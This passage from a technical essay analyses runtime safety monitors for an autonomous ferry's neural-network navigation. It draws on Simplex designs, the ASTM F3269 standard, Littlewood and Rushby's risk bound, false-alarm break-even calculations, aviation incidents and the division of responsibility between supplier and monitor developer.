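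Overruling commands creates a further problem if the main controller learns during operation. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that when a filter replaces different unsafe commands with the same safe one, the controller cannot learn from the results which of its own commands was worse. A ferry's navigation system might order full speed towards a canoe, record that the ferry stopped safely, and learn that the order was harmless. They propose blending in the safe command within the learning controller itself, so that learning takes the intervention into account. This improves learning, but on the ferry it would move the monitor's work into the supplier's product and end the separation between the two companies.

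### Repeated switching

Suppose the monitor takes over when the ferry comes within 30 metres of a pier and returns control as soon as the distance exceeds 30 metres. If the navigation system is still set to approach the pier, control may switch between the two several times a second, and the thrusters reverse each time. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out the machinery. Filters can also cause it when small fluctuations near the boundary switch a constraint on and off.

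Slower switching can cause a larger oscillation, even between two controllers that are each stable. For example, suppose each new controller lets the bow's swing grow by 20% over the two seconds after a handover before reducing it. If the monitor switches every two seconds, neither controller starts reducing the swing, and after ten handovers it is about six times as large.

One remedy is a minimum time between handovers, long enough for each controller to reduce the swing from what it was at takeover. Another is hysteresis, using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a smaller region around its path. Varying this margin in simulation made no systematic difference, probably because their recoverable set was much larger than the region. On a ferry in a narrow channel, the two could be close in size.

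Neither remedy removes a lasting fault in the main controller. If the monitor takes control at 30 metres from the pier and returns it at 40 metres, a ferry moving at half a metre per second will go back and forth every 40 seconds. After a second intervention, the fallback should probably keep control until a person has found the cause.

### ASTM F3269

Aviation has a published standard for this architecture, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. It wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft, so a ferry company could use it only as a model.

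The standard calls the main controller the "complex function", and this may be anything that has not gone through aviation's usual approval process, including a neural network. Around it are four components:

- An input manager checks incoming data for plausibility and consistency.
- A safety monitor decides which controller should be in charge.
- A switch carries out the decision and passes on exactly one controller's output.
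- One or more recovery functions act as fallbacks.

All four must be "assured", meaning that sufficient evidence shows they meet the required level of rigour. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this is the level that the complex function itself would have needed. If a fault in the main controller could cause a crash, the monitor must therefore meet the strictest requirements. A neural network that monitors another neural network would be as hard to approve as the one it monitors. The input manager can accept data from unassured sources, but checking that a danger score lies between 0 and 1 does not ensure that the score is correct.

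The designer must also work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. If the ferry's monitors need 200 metres of visibility and its fallbacks can cope with winds of up to 12 metres per second, the navigation system may operate only when both conditions hold. Where there is a gap in coverage, the designer must add a monitor or a fallback, or prohibit operation in those conditions.

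The standard requires some measures against interference and only recommends others. The designer "shall" account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and "shall" prevent harmful jumps when control is transferred. The designer "should" prevent frequent switching and set an acceptable false alarm rate. A monitor that often stops an aircraft's mission for no reason could therefore comply with the mandatory rules. The standard also does not cover hardware and software integration, where competition for processor time and memory arises.

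### Synergistic Simplex

Under F3269, recovery functions may use only assured data. This protects them from the main controller's mistakes, but it also deprives them of useful information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this restriction for self-driving cars.

The work builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design whose safety layer detects obstacles from laser measurements with a simple geometric method. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked safely to one side.

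Synergistic Simplex adds a two-way exchange between the safety layer and the neural network. The safety layer receives lane boundaries from the network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. The safety layer can also send the network's planner the position of an obstacle the planner has missed, and it overrides the planner only if the new plan is still unsafe.

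Bansal and colleagues tested the first direction in a driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each of two situations. They made the network "miss" a parked obstacle by replaying commands from a run on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed every time, while both safety designs always braked to a halt and so never finished the route. The designs differed when the obstacle stood beside the lane:

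| Design | Collisions | Emergency stops | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0 of 10 | None | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane data only | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The test of the second direction used a different simulator and a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane because the planner often changed lanes before the car had to brake. No test combined both directions.

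Sending information to the planner costs no independence, since the safety layer checks the new plan like any other. It does cost time, and the supplier has to build a planner that accepts such information. Using the network's lane data is riskier. Bansal and colleagues proved that the safety layer still protects the car when only obstacle detection fails. For the case in which lane detection fails too, they derived the probability of an unsafe outcome:

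*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁).

Here *f*₁ is the probability that the lane error causes trouble by itself, *f*₂ is the probability that the missed obstacle causes trouble when nothing intervenes, and *f*₃ is the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. In Perception Simplex, the lane error can't mislead the safety layer, so the risk is *f*₁. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk is 20% for Perception Simplex, 56% for Synergistic Simplex and 92% without a safety layer.

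Bansal and colleagues consider the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety once lane detection fails. The size of that risk depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together. They treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test a single neural network produced both from the same camera and laser data, so low sun or a dirty lens could easily affect both. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car.

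Similarly, a rule that stops the ferry for anything solid within 30 metres would stop it for every boat moored beside its route. The safety layer could avoid this by using the navigation system's outline of the moorings. But if the navigation system drew the outline too wide, both systems would ignore a canoe inside it. A fixed chart of the moorings would be a better source because low sun does not alter it.

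### When stopping is dangerous

The car in these tests could always brake, and the ferry's fallback is also just to stop. In a shipping lane, stopping may be the wrong response. Suppose the ferry is halfway across a lane 100 metres wide, and a cargo ship that cannot stop or turn in time is approaching at 10 knots from 600 metres away. The ship will arrive in just under two minutes. If the ferry continues, it leaves the lane in 16 seconds.

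If a false alarm stops the ferry, it still has 27 metres of the lane to cross. It needs about 16 seconds to clear the lane from a standstill, so the supervisor has to order a restart within about 100 seconds of the alarm. An attentive supervisor with a working connection can do this. If the connection has failed, the monitor causes a collision on a crossing that would have been safe. Because the fallback can only stop the ferry, the ferry was outside the fallback's recoverable set even though the water ahead was empty.

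A better fallback would finish the crossing or turn back, but it would then have to detect other traffic and choose a route, which makes it harder to verify and more like the system it is supposed to replace. He et al. suggest several fallbacks for their taxiing aircraft, from estimating its position without the camera to stopping and contacting a remote operator, but someone still has to write the rule that chooses among them. In a German cargo drone project described by Nagarajan et al., the fallback ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. This is acceptable only because the route avoids populated land.

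The ferry company could plan in the same way and check the traffic before the ferry enters the lane. If an interrupted crossing can take three minutes, the ferry should wait whenever a ship is due within three minutes, which is about 930 metres at 10 knots. The ferry could then stop inside the lane and still have time to finish crossing before a ship arrived.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a related check in a driving simulator. They injected commands that were safe at the time but made the trip fail later, for example by leading into a restricted zone or wasting fuel. With an ordinary Simplex monitor, 44% of trips succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted whether the trip could still succeed raised this to 73%. A version that checked only the trip's current state detected faults in 41% of cases,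 but success stayed at 44% because it usually reacted too late.

### Warnings to a person

A monitor that only warns the supervisor cannot by itself stop the ferry in front of a ship, but the supervisor's reaction time adds to the distance the ferry needs to stop. If the monitor needs 4 seconds, the supervisor 8 and the thrusters 1, the ferry covers 40 metres before it starts to slow and another 23 before it stops, so the warning process would have to begin 63 metres from the canoe.

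ASTM allows a person to be either the main controller or the fallback. In its example of a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the pilot is the unassured component, and an autopilot takes over when impact is imminent. Test programmes for autonomous aircraft often do the reverse and use a safety pilot as the last fallback. A safety pilot watches one aircraft closely, whereas a supervisor ashore may have to monitor several ferries and assess many alarms.

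People respond less to alarms that are often false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the proportion of alarms that were true. If half the ferry's warnings are false, a supervisor who behaves like this will act on only 45% of dangerous situations, even if the monitor detects 90% of them. For a system that rarely fails, far more than half of the warnings may be false.

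Professionals do not always react this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings of possible collisions between aircraft, nearly half of them false. Control centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored true warnings or responded more slowly. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

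The air traffic controllers could check each warning against their own view of the traffic, while the students could judge an alarm by little more than how often earlier alarms had been true. A ferry supervisor who receives only a red light is in the students' position. Live radar and camera images with the suspected obstacle marked would help the supervisor check the warning as the controllers did, if there is time to look at them.

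## When false alarms outweigh the failures a monitor catches

Whether a monitor makes the ferry safer depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake and how serious the consequences are. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) combines these quantities in a formula for the total risk of a monitored system, including both missed failures (Type 1) and false interventions (Type 2).

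### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, in the early 1990s. The plant had two systems that could shut down the reactor. One contained about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a component like the second "possibly perfect", because there is some probability that its design will never cause a critical failure.

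For a complex controller with a possibly perfect monitor, they derived this upper limit:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + FA × PB1) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB2 × PB2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c₁ | Cost of a missed failure |
| M₁ | Missed failures per hour caused by parts that the controller and the monitor share, such as a sensor |
| FA | Controller failures per hour from all other causes |
| PB1 | Probability that the monitor has any flaw that could make it miss a failure |
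| c₂ | Cost of a false intervention |
| M₂ | False interventions per hour caused by shared parts |
| FB2 | False interventions per hour if the monitor has a flaw that can cause them |
| PB2 | Probability that the monitor has such a flaw |

Suppose the ferry's navigation system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so FA is 0.0001. The monitor is a simple rule, and assessors put PB1, the probability that it has a relevant flaw, at 1 in 1,000, which Littlewood and Rushby consider a modest claim. FA × PB1 is therefore one missed failure in 10 million hours. But if the two systems share a radar that fails unnoticed once in a million hours, M₁ is ten times as large as FA × PB1, and a better rule would hardly reduce the risk.

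Multiplying FA by PB1 looks like the mistake of multiplying two error rates, which gives too low a figure when both systems find the same situations hard. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the mistake in three steps:

1. A missed failure requires the controller to fail and the monitor not to react.
2. A monitor that does not react to a failure must have a flaw. The probability of a missed failure is therefore no higher than the probability that the controller fails and the monitor has a flaw.
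3. The monitor either has a flaw or does not, and this is equally true in fog and in sunshine. Knowing that it has one says nothing about whether the controller will fail in the next minute, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is deliberately pessimistic because it treats a flawed monitor as if it missed every failure. It also requires assessors to keep their doubts about the two components separate. Littlewood and Rushby find this separation plausible if the monitor checks a simple property from the safety case while the controller follows a long, detailed specification.

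The second half of the formula sets a harder target because only the monitor can cause a false intervention, so the controller's low failure rate does not help. Where false interventions have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 may have to be as low as one in a million, although extensive testing without a single false alarm could justify a less strict target.

### A neural network's miss rate

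Nobody can plausibly claim that a neural network reading camera images will never miss a dangerous situation, and its developer usually publishes a miss rate above zero. For Littlewood and Rushby, one failure in the final tests rules out a claim of perfection. PB1 is then 1, and the first half of the formula becomes c₁ × (M₁ + FA). The formula is still correct, but the risk it gives with a learned monitor is the same as without one.

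Replacing PB1 with the network's average miss rate would be wrong. A flaw is a permanent property of the monitor, whereas a miss depends on the situation, so the third step of the argument would fail and the covariance would have to be included again. Littlewood and Rushby say this covariance is typically unknown and hard to estimate.

The remaining option is to measure m, the probability that the monitor misses a failure given that the controller has failed. The rate of missed failures is then FA × m by the definition of conditional probability. This doesn't require assuming independence. But m is specific to one pairing of monitor and controller, so its measured value may no longer be correct after the supplier updates the navigation system.

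Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, measured how much m can change. In their simulation, a robot arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a fixed vision-language model (a neural network that answers questions about images) judged from one camera image whether the arm had succeeded. One common failure was a "hover", in which the arm still held the cube above the tray's floor. The researchers trained the arm's controller only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, so it had no opportunity to learn to fool the judge.

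| | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge had not changed, but the remaining hovers were harder to see because more of them were below the rim of the tray, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

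Training made the robot safer overall because it hovered much less often, but the judge became less useful. By these figures, the judge caught a hover in about 11% of attempts before training and 0.9% afterwards. A false-alarm rate that was just worth tolerating before training would have been far too high afterwards.

The exact numbers depend on this robot and camera. About half of the rise in the miss rate also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, so that half came from the fitting procedure and not from selecting successes. A ferry company would have to measure m again after either kind of update, so the cause makes little difference to it.

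### The break-even rate

Without a monitor, the navigation system's failures cost c₁ × FA per hour. With a monitor that prevents every accident it detects in time, they cost c₁ × FA × m, but false interventions add c₂ × f, where f is the number of false interventions per hour. The monitor is therefore worth having if

c₁ × FA × (1 − m) > c₂ × f.

Failures from shared parts, M₁, occur with or without the monitor, so they do not affect the comparison. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes similar measures called safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, which correspond here to c₁ × FA × (1 − m), c₁ × FA × m and c₂ × f.

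Suppose again that the navigation system fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses 20% of these failures, and a missed failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a false intervention. For the monitor to prevent more harm than it causes, the false intervention rate f must stay below 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.08 per hour. This is one false intervention every 12.5 hours, or slightly more than one per operating day.

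At 10 decisions a second, the monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the limit allows about two false alarms per million decisions. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would look excellent in most image-recognition tests, but here it produces 36 false alarms an hour, 450 times the limit.

These alarms would probably come in clusters, because glare that confuses the network in one image is still there in the next. If each cluster lasts five seconds and causes only one intervention, 36 false alarms an hour cause 0.72 interventions an hour, still nine times the limit. Clustering also makes it less effective to wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If errors were independent, waiting would reduce the rate to one in a million decisions, or 0.036 an hour, which is below the limit. But if half of all false alarms are followed by another, the rate only falls from 36 to 18 an hour.

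The limit changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Highest acceptable rate of false interventions |
|---|---|
| None | One in 12.5 hours |
| The monitor catches every failure | One in 10 hours |
| The monitor misses half of all failures | One in 20 hours |
| The navigation system fails a tenth as often | One in 125 hours |
| The monitor only warns, and a missed failure costs 100,000 times as much as a false warning | 8 per hour |
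| A false stop is dangerous, and a missed failure costs only 10 times as much | One in 1,250 hours |

Perfect detection would raise the limit on false alarms by only a quarter, while changing the monitor's authority can change the limit by a factor of thousands. A more reliable navigation system also makes the limit stricter, because the monitor has fewer failures to catch but as many opportunities for false alarms.

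At the limit in the original example, the monitor makes 1,000 false interventions for every justified one. This may be acceptable in theory if each causes a few minutes' delay. But a supervisor who sees 1,000 unnecessary stops before a necessary one will probably restart the ferry without checking carefully, and passengers may switch to the bus.

The false-alarm rate f is also much easier to measure than the miss rate m. If the monitor runs in shadow mode for about 38 hours without a false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that f is below 0.08 per hour. To be equally confident that m is below 20%, the operator would need to see the monitor detect 14 navigation system failures without missing any. At one failure in 10,000 hours, a ferry that runs 15 hours a day would take more than 25 years to have that many, so the operator has to estimate m from simulated or injected failures.

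### American Airlines Flight 903

False interventions can be dangerous even if their average rate is low, because they may happen at the worst moments. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators, the crew believed that the automatic throttle was holding the speed at 210 knots, but it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots, stalled, rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet, seriously injuring one passenger.

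During the upset, the pilots' main displays went blank for two to three seconds. The computers behind the displays monitored their own input data and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of unreliable data, which made them reset and test themselves. But the data were accurate, because the aircraft was rolling that fast. At a moment when, in the first officer's words, "the situation was at its gravest", the pilots were left with standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

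FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB attributed the upset to the crew, who had let the speed drop and then used the wrong recovery technique. The monitor did not cause the stall, and the aircraft recovered, but the blank displays made a dangerous situation worse. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset.

Airbus told the NTSB that nobody had previously reported a reset of this kind during an upset, so f was probably very low. The break-even calculation could have justified the monitor if someone had based c₂ on a typical reset, in which the displays disappear for a few seconds in level flight. The calculation fails because it multiplies an average rate by an average cost, but extreme movements triggered the monitor, and that is when pilots need their displays most.

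The same thing could happen on the ferry. Suppose it spends 1% of its time in close encounters with other boats. Outside them, the monitor makes 0.01 false interventions an hour, each causing a loss of 1 unit. During them, it makes 1 an hour, each causing a loss of 100 units because a sudden stop confuses the other boat. The overall loss is about 1 unit an hour (0.99 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 × 100). This is 25 times the 0.04 units an hour found by multiplying the time-averaged rate (about 0.02 an hour) by the time-averaged loss per intervention (about 2 units). The operator should therefore calculate c₂ × f separately for each kind of situation and add the results, weighted by how much time the ferry spends in each.

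Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor on Flight 903 worked as intended. Its designers had chosen a poor sign of faulty data, and flawless software cannot correct that choice. Littlewood and Rushby therefore doubt that a monitor was the right solution, and suggest alternatives such as checksums, extra digits that reveal whether data have changed in transmission. The same objection applies to the ferry's 30-metre radar rule, because proving that the program follows the rule does not prove that stopping is safe.

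### The A340 that ran out of fuel in two tanks

Designers can also overcorrect and suppress a warning that the crew needs. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power over the Netherlands. About 12 minutes later, a second engine began to fail. The tanks feeding both engines were empty, although the aircraft still carried well over 20 tonnes of fuel. The pilots restored the second engine by opening valves between the tanks and landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

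*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, traced the problem to the two computers that moved fuel between the tanks, one in charge and one on standby. Almost eight hours before the first engine lost power, the outputs of the computer in charge failed, so neither its commands to the pumps nor its warnings to the pilots got through. The standby computer did not take over, possibly because earlier faults had lowered its health rating below that of the computer in charge.

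As a backup, a separate device measured the fuel level and sent its own low-fuel signal, which should have come about 20 minutes before the engine stopped. But the computer that displayed warnings ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them still seemed to be working.

The AAIB does not explain why the designers included this condition. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that they wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensor data than the backup and could judge the fuel level more accurately. If so, the designers made a poor choice by accepting a higher m to reduce f. A false low-fuel warning takes the pilots a few minutes to check, but a missed one can stop an engine, so the crew could have tolerated quite a few false warnings.

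The investigation also found a better documented problem with false alarms. In each fuel computer, a second processor checked the commands of the first, but their clocks drifted apart, so the processors often disagreed when nothing was wrong. In the three months before the incident, the airline's seven aircraft of this type recorded a fuel computer fault on 39% of flights. The airline told its crews that they did not need to log an isolated fault if a reset cleared it. Mechanics usually reset the computer, ran a test and released the aircraft. On G-VATL, the crew reset both computers before departure and saw another fault message just after takeoff. They tried another reset, which did not work, and continued the flight.

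The AAIB concluded that the clock problem would not have stopped the fuel transfer by itself. But crews and mechanics had learned from it that a fuel computer fault usually meant nothing. If flights averaged 10 hours, faults on 39% of flights would mean at least 0.04 faults an hour, half the limit in the ferry example. That rate would have been acceptable under the break-even formula because the formula treats m as fixed. When a person has to respond to the alarm, frequent false alarms can raise m because people stop investigating.

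Airbus addressed the two problems separately. It added wiring and changed the software so that the backup signal could trigger a warning even if a fuel computer was still running. It also changed how the processors checked each other, after which the false fault messages became rare. This second change removed the cause of the false alarms, so it did not require anyone to ignore an alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. According to the AAIB's timeline, the tank feeding the first engine dropped below its refill level seven minutes after the transfers stopped, while more than five tonnes remained in the centre tank. A rule comparing the levels in these two tanks could have warned the crew more than seven hours earlier. It would probably have raised few false alarms, because fuel should not stay distributed that way when the system is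 working.

### Alarms judged by their consequences

Accidents show the harm a monitor's mistakes can do, but not how often those mistakes happen. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured both in simulation, using two neural networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The arm failed in 262 of 1,562 attempts at household-style tasks. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points and resumed the attempt several times from many of them. In some of these branches the network carried on as before, while in others the arm first made a scripted recovery movement. The 128,340 branches let the researchers compare outcomes with and without an intervention.

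They also calculated when it pays to stop the arm at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. In condensed notation, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/k.

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, s is the average saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and k is the average net loss from interrupting a successful one. The formula has the same structure as the ferry's, with d in place of 1 − m and s/k in place of c₁/c₂, but f* is a share of successful attempts, not a rate per hour.

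One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. With the first network, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 87.9% of the failures. Detection came after an average of 133 of the 220 steps allowed, saving 87 steps each time. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the running time of a typical successful attempt, so each detection saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets. A false alarm carried a penalty of about 1.24, including the new attempt. With 0.159 failures per success, the monitor would break even if it interrupted 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24, or about 1%, of successful attempts. It interrupted 7.25%, so the operator would have done better without it. With the second network, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

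Better detection would not have been enough, because even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, its false alarms would outweigh the failures it caught once it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

The monitors did much better on standard test scores. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five common measures of detection and timing to several monitors on several sets of attempts, and the monitors passed in 61 of 75 cases. They passed in none of 15 cases when the test was whether acting on the alarms was better overall than never intervening. These counts overlap and are not independent tests.

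One reason is that every failure in the data was a timeout after 220 steps, so failed attempts were always longer than successful ones. A monitor that only counted steps could separate the two groups perfectly without using any information about the robot. Another reason is that thresholds did not carry over to new data. The researchers set them for a 5% false-alarm rate, but one type of monitor reached 26.5%. When they chose thresholds to minimise cost instead, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the new data.

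Some monitors helped when failures were common. One monitor slightly reduced the cost for a deliberately weakened controller that failed in 34% of attempts. This fits the formula, since a higher p means there are more failures to catch.

The 2.0% to 3.3% ceiling should not be applied to ships. In these simulations, a failure only wasted time, and the scene needed a reset afterwards anyway. The first monitor had to catch about 14 failures to offset one false alarm, whereas in the ferry example one prevented accident offsets 1,000. The researchers varied the weight given to time, and the monitor was still a net loss, but they never included damage. If each detection had also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, the same monitor would have broken even at its actual false-alarm rate. That is a low threshold for a real robot, which can break a glass or injure someone.

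The finding most relevant to the ferry is that recovery was often unlikely even after a correct alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a failing attempt as recoverable if, at some saved point, they estimated at least an even chance of completing the task. Of the first network's 66 failures, 14 were recoverable if the network carried on and 34 if the scripted movement was also available. The other 32 were not recoverable by either method, however early the alarm came. With the weakened controllers, the scripted movement made fewer failures recoverable than carrying on did.

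The ferry's break-even formula counts every detected failure as a prevented accident. If the fallback controller prevents the accident in only half of these cases, the benefit halves, and so does the limit on false interventions, from 0.08 to 0.04 per hour. A company that buys a monitor therefore has to test it together with the fallback controller and measure how often the fallback succeeds when the alarm comes late.

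## Does a third-party monitor weaken the supplier's responsibility?

Even a monitor that prevents more harm than it causes will sometimes be involved in an accident, and the parties then have to settle who is responsible. Haugen feared that a third-party monitor would leave the supplier less responsible for its own control system. Whether it does depends partly on what "responsible" means.

### Four kinds of responsibility

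Suppose the ferry's navigation system mistakes a canoe for a log and the ferry hits it. People who ask who was responsible may be asking any of four questions.

| Kind of responsibility | Question after the collision |
|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose acts or omissions contributed to it? |
| Having a task | Who was supposed to prevent it? |
| Having to explain | Who must account for what they did? |
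| Having to pay | Who compensates the canoeist or faces a penalty? |

The list roughly follows *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and treats the duty to explain as part of moral responsibility. So does the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an article on military teams of humans and AI. A neural network can cause harm and have a task, but it cannot have legal or moral duties, so the duties to explain and to pay always fall to people or companies.

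Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the harm. In the canoe accident, the set includes the navigation system's error, the monitor's failure to react and the canoe's presence on the route. If any one of these had been absent, the others would not have led to a collision, so all three are causes. A monitor therefore adds a possible cause but does not remove the supplier's.

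Tasks work in much the same way, since two companies can both have the task of preventing the same collision. Compensation is different because the loss is a fixed sum, so whatever the monitor's developer pays reduces what the supplier has to pay.

### The blurred-boundary argument

Haugen made the argument in only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A supplier can be responsible for a control system only if it is clear where that system ends.
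2. A third-party monitor built into the running system makes this unclear.
3. The monitor therefore undermines the supplier's responsibility.

Haugen also compared such a monitor with a human operator, who has to notice when the system can no longer cope and possibly take control. A monitor that can stop the ferry does part of this job. Unlike a captain, though, it is a program that runs on the same computer as the navigation system and commands the same thrusters, so it is easy to mistake it for a component of that system.

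The first premise is plausible for responsibility for tasks. Porter and colleagues propose that a task should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. A supplier that does not know where its system ends can hardly have a clearly stated task. The premise is much less plausible for responsibility for causing harm, because a faulty command contributes to a collision wherever the system's boundary lies.

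### Four accidents on the ferry

In the canoe accident, the monitor missed the failure. The navigation system's commands reached the thrusters unchanged, so the boundary is clear and the second premise is false. The supplier's system made an error that it was the supplier's job to prevent. The monitor's developer may have done everything it promised. If it stated a miss rate of 20%, everyone should have expected the monitor to miss one failure in five, and showing that the true rate is higher would take many failures.

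Next, suppose the monitor stops the ferry in front of a cargo ship although the navigation system was working properly, and the two vessels collide. The false stop and a fallback controller that can only stop the ferry together caused the collision. The supplier is still responsible for the navigation system, but it can no longer promise on its own that the ferry will keep clear of other vessels. The companies may also disagree about whether the stop was false, since the monitor's developer could argue that the ferry had been about to hit something else. A recording of the crossing shows only what happened, so they would have to replay it in a simulator without the stop.

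The second premise is most convincing when the monitor causes a delay. Suppose another company's monitor only keeps a log, but its memory traffic slows the supplier's thruster control program on the same computer. A correct command arrives late, and the ferry hits the quay. Each company can show that its software passed its tests, because the fault appears only when both programs run together. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in isolating a person's contribution when people share control with automated systems.

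Finally, the supplier may retrain the navigation network and so change the meaning of the internal values that the monitor reads. Three weeks later, the monitor misses a failure it would have caught before the update. The boundary between the two companies' software is clear, but nobody was responsible for telling the monitor's developer about the update. The supplier has undermined the monitor developer's ability to do its job, which is the reverse of what Haugen described.

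The argument is therefore strong for hidden interference and weak for ordinary missed failures. Putting the monitor on separate hardware with a read-only connection would prevent most hidden interference but would not help with the update.

### Naming an integrator and dividing the tasks

One reply to Haugen is that the IACS requirements already make an integrator responsible for the combination. In the delay case, the integrator must check that the thruster control still meets its deadlines with the monitor running.

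After delivery, however, the integrator is normally the ferry company, which may have neither the expertise nor the supplier's timing data. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) discusses the danger of a "liability sink", a human operator who absorbs the blame for an AI system's outputs without having created or fully understood them. A small ferry company could end up in the same position. To do the integrator's job, it needs the supplier's data, a budget for tests and the right to refuse a monitor that fails them.

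Ryan and colleagues also discuss the "problem of many hands", a term from Thompson. So many people contribute to a complex system that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. Their response is to write down in advance who is responsible for what, and then to look for tasks that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. For the four accidents, the list might begin like this:

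| Accident | Preventive task | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failure | Make the navigation system safe enough without a monitor | Supplier |
| Missed failure | Measure the miss rate on the navigation system's own failures | Monitor's developer |
| False stop | Decide where on the route the monitor may stop the ferry | Integrator |
| Delay | Time the thruster control with the monitor running | Integrator, using the supplier's deadlines |
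| Update | Announce the new version before installing it | Supplier |
| Update | Retest the monitor on the new version | Monitor's developer |

Duplicated tasks can be dangerous too. If both companies check the camera for frozen images, each may treat its own check as the backup and put little work into it.

A written list can also protect people from unfair blame, because those who did their tasks properly can show it. But Ryan and colleagues point out that engineers have not yet agreed on what good practice is for machine learning, so even if the list names who must test the monitor, the parties may still disagree about how much testing is enough.

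Event logs help to establish which task somebody failed to do, but only if they record the right information. After the delay accident, in which the ferry hit the quay, a log of commands without precise times would record the correct command but not the delay.

### DNV's assurance contracts

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, DNV researchers McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe a real project on which they faced the problem of divided responsibility. An attempt to write a single safety case for the navigation of an autonomous ferry proved impractical because the argument needed too many elements with too many dependencies, and the companies that shared responsibility did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other.

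The researchers therefore divided the argument into modules that match the parties' responsibilities. They connected the modules with contracts, each consisting of assumptions and a guarantee. A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do. In simplified form, three of the ferry's components had these contracts:

| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
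| Situational awareness | The properties and behaviour of obstacles in the area | Data on the obstacles and on the ferry itself |
| Motion planning | A valid route, complete data, and a positioning system that carries out its instructions | The ferry keeps a safe distance from obstacles |
| Positioning system | An instruction that states where the ferry should go | The ferry goes there |

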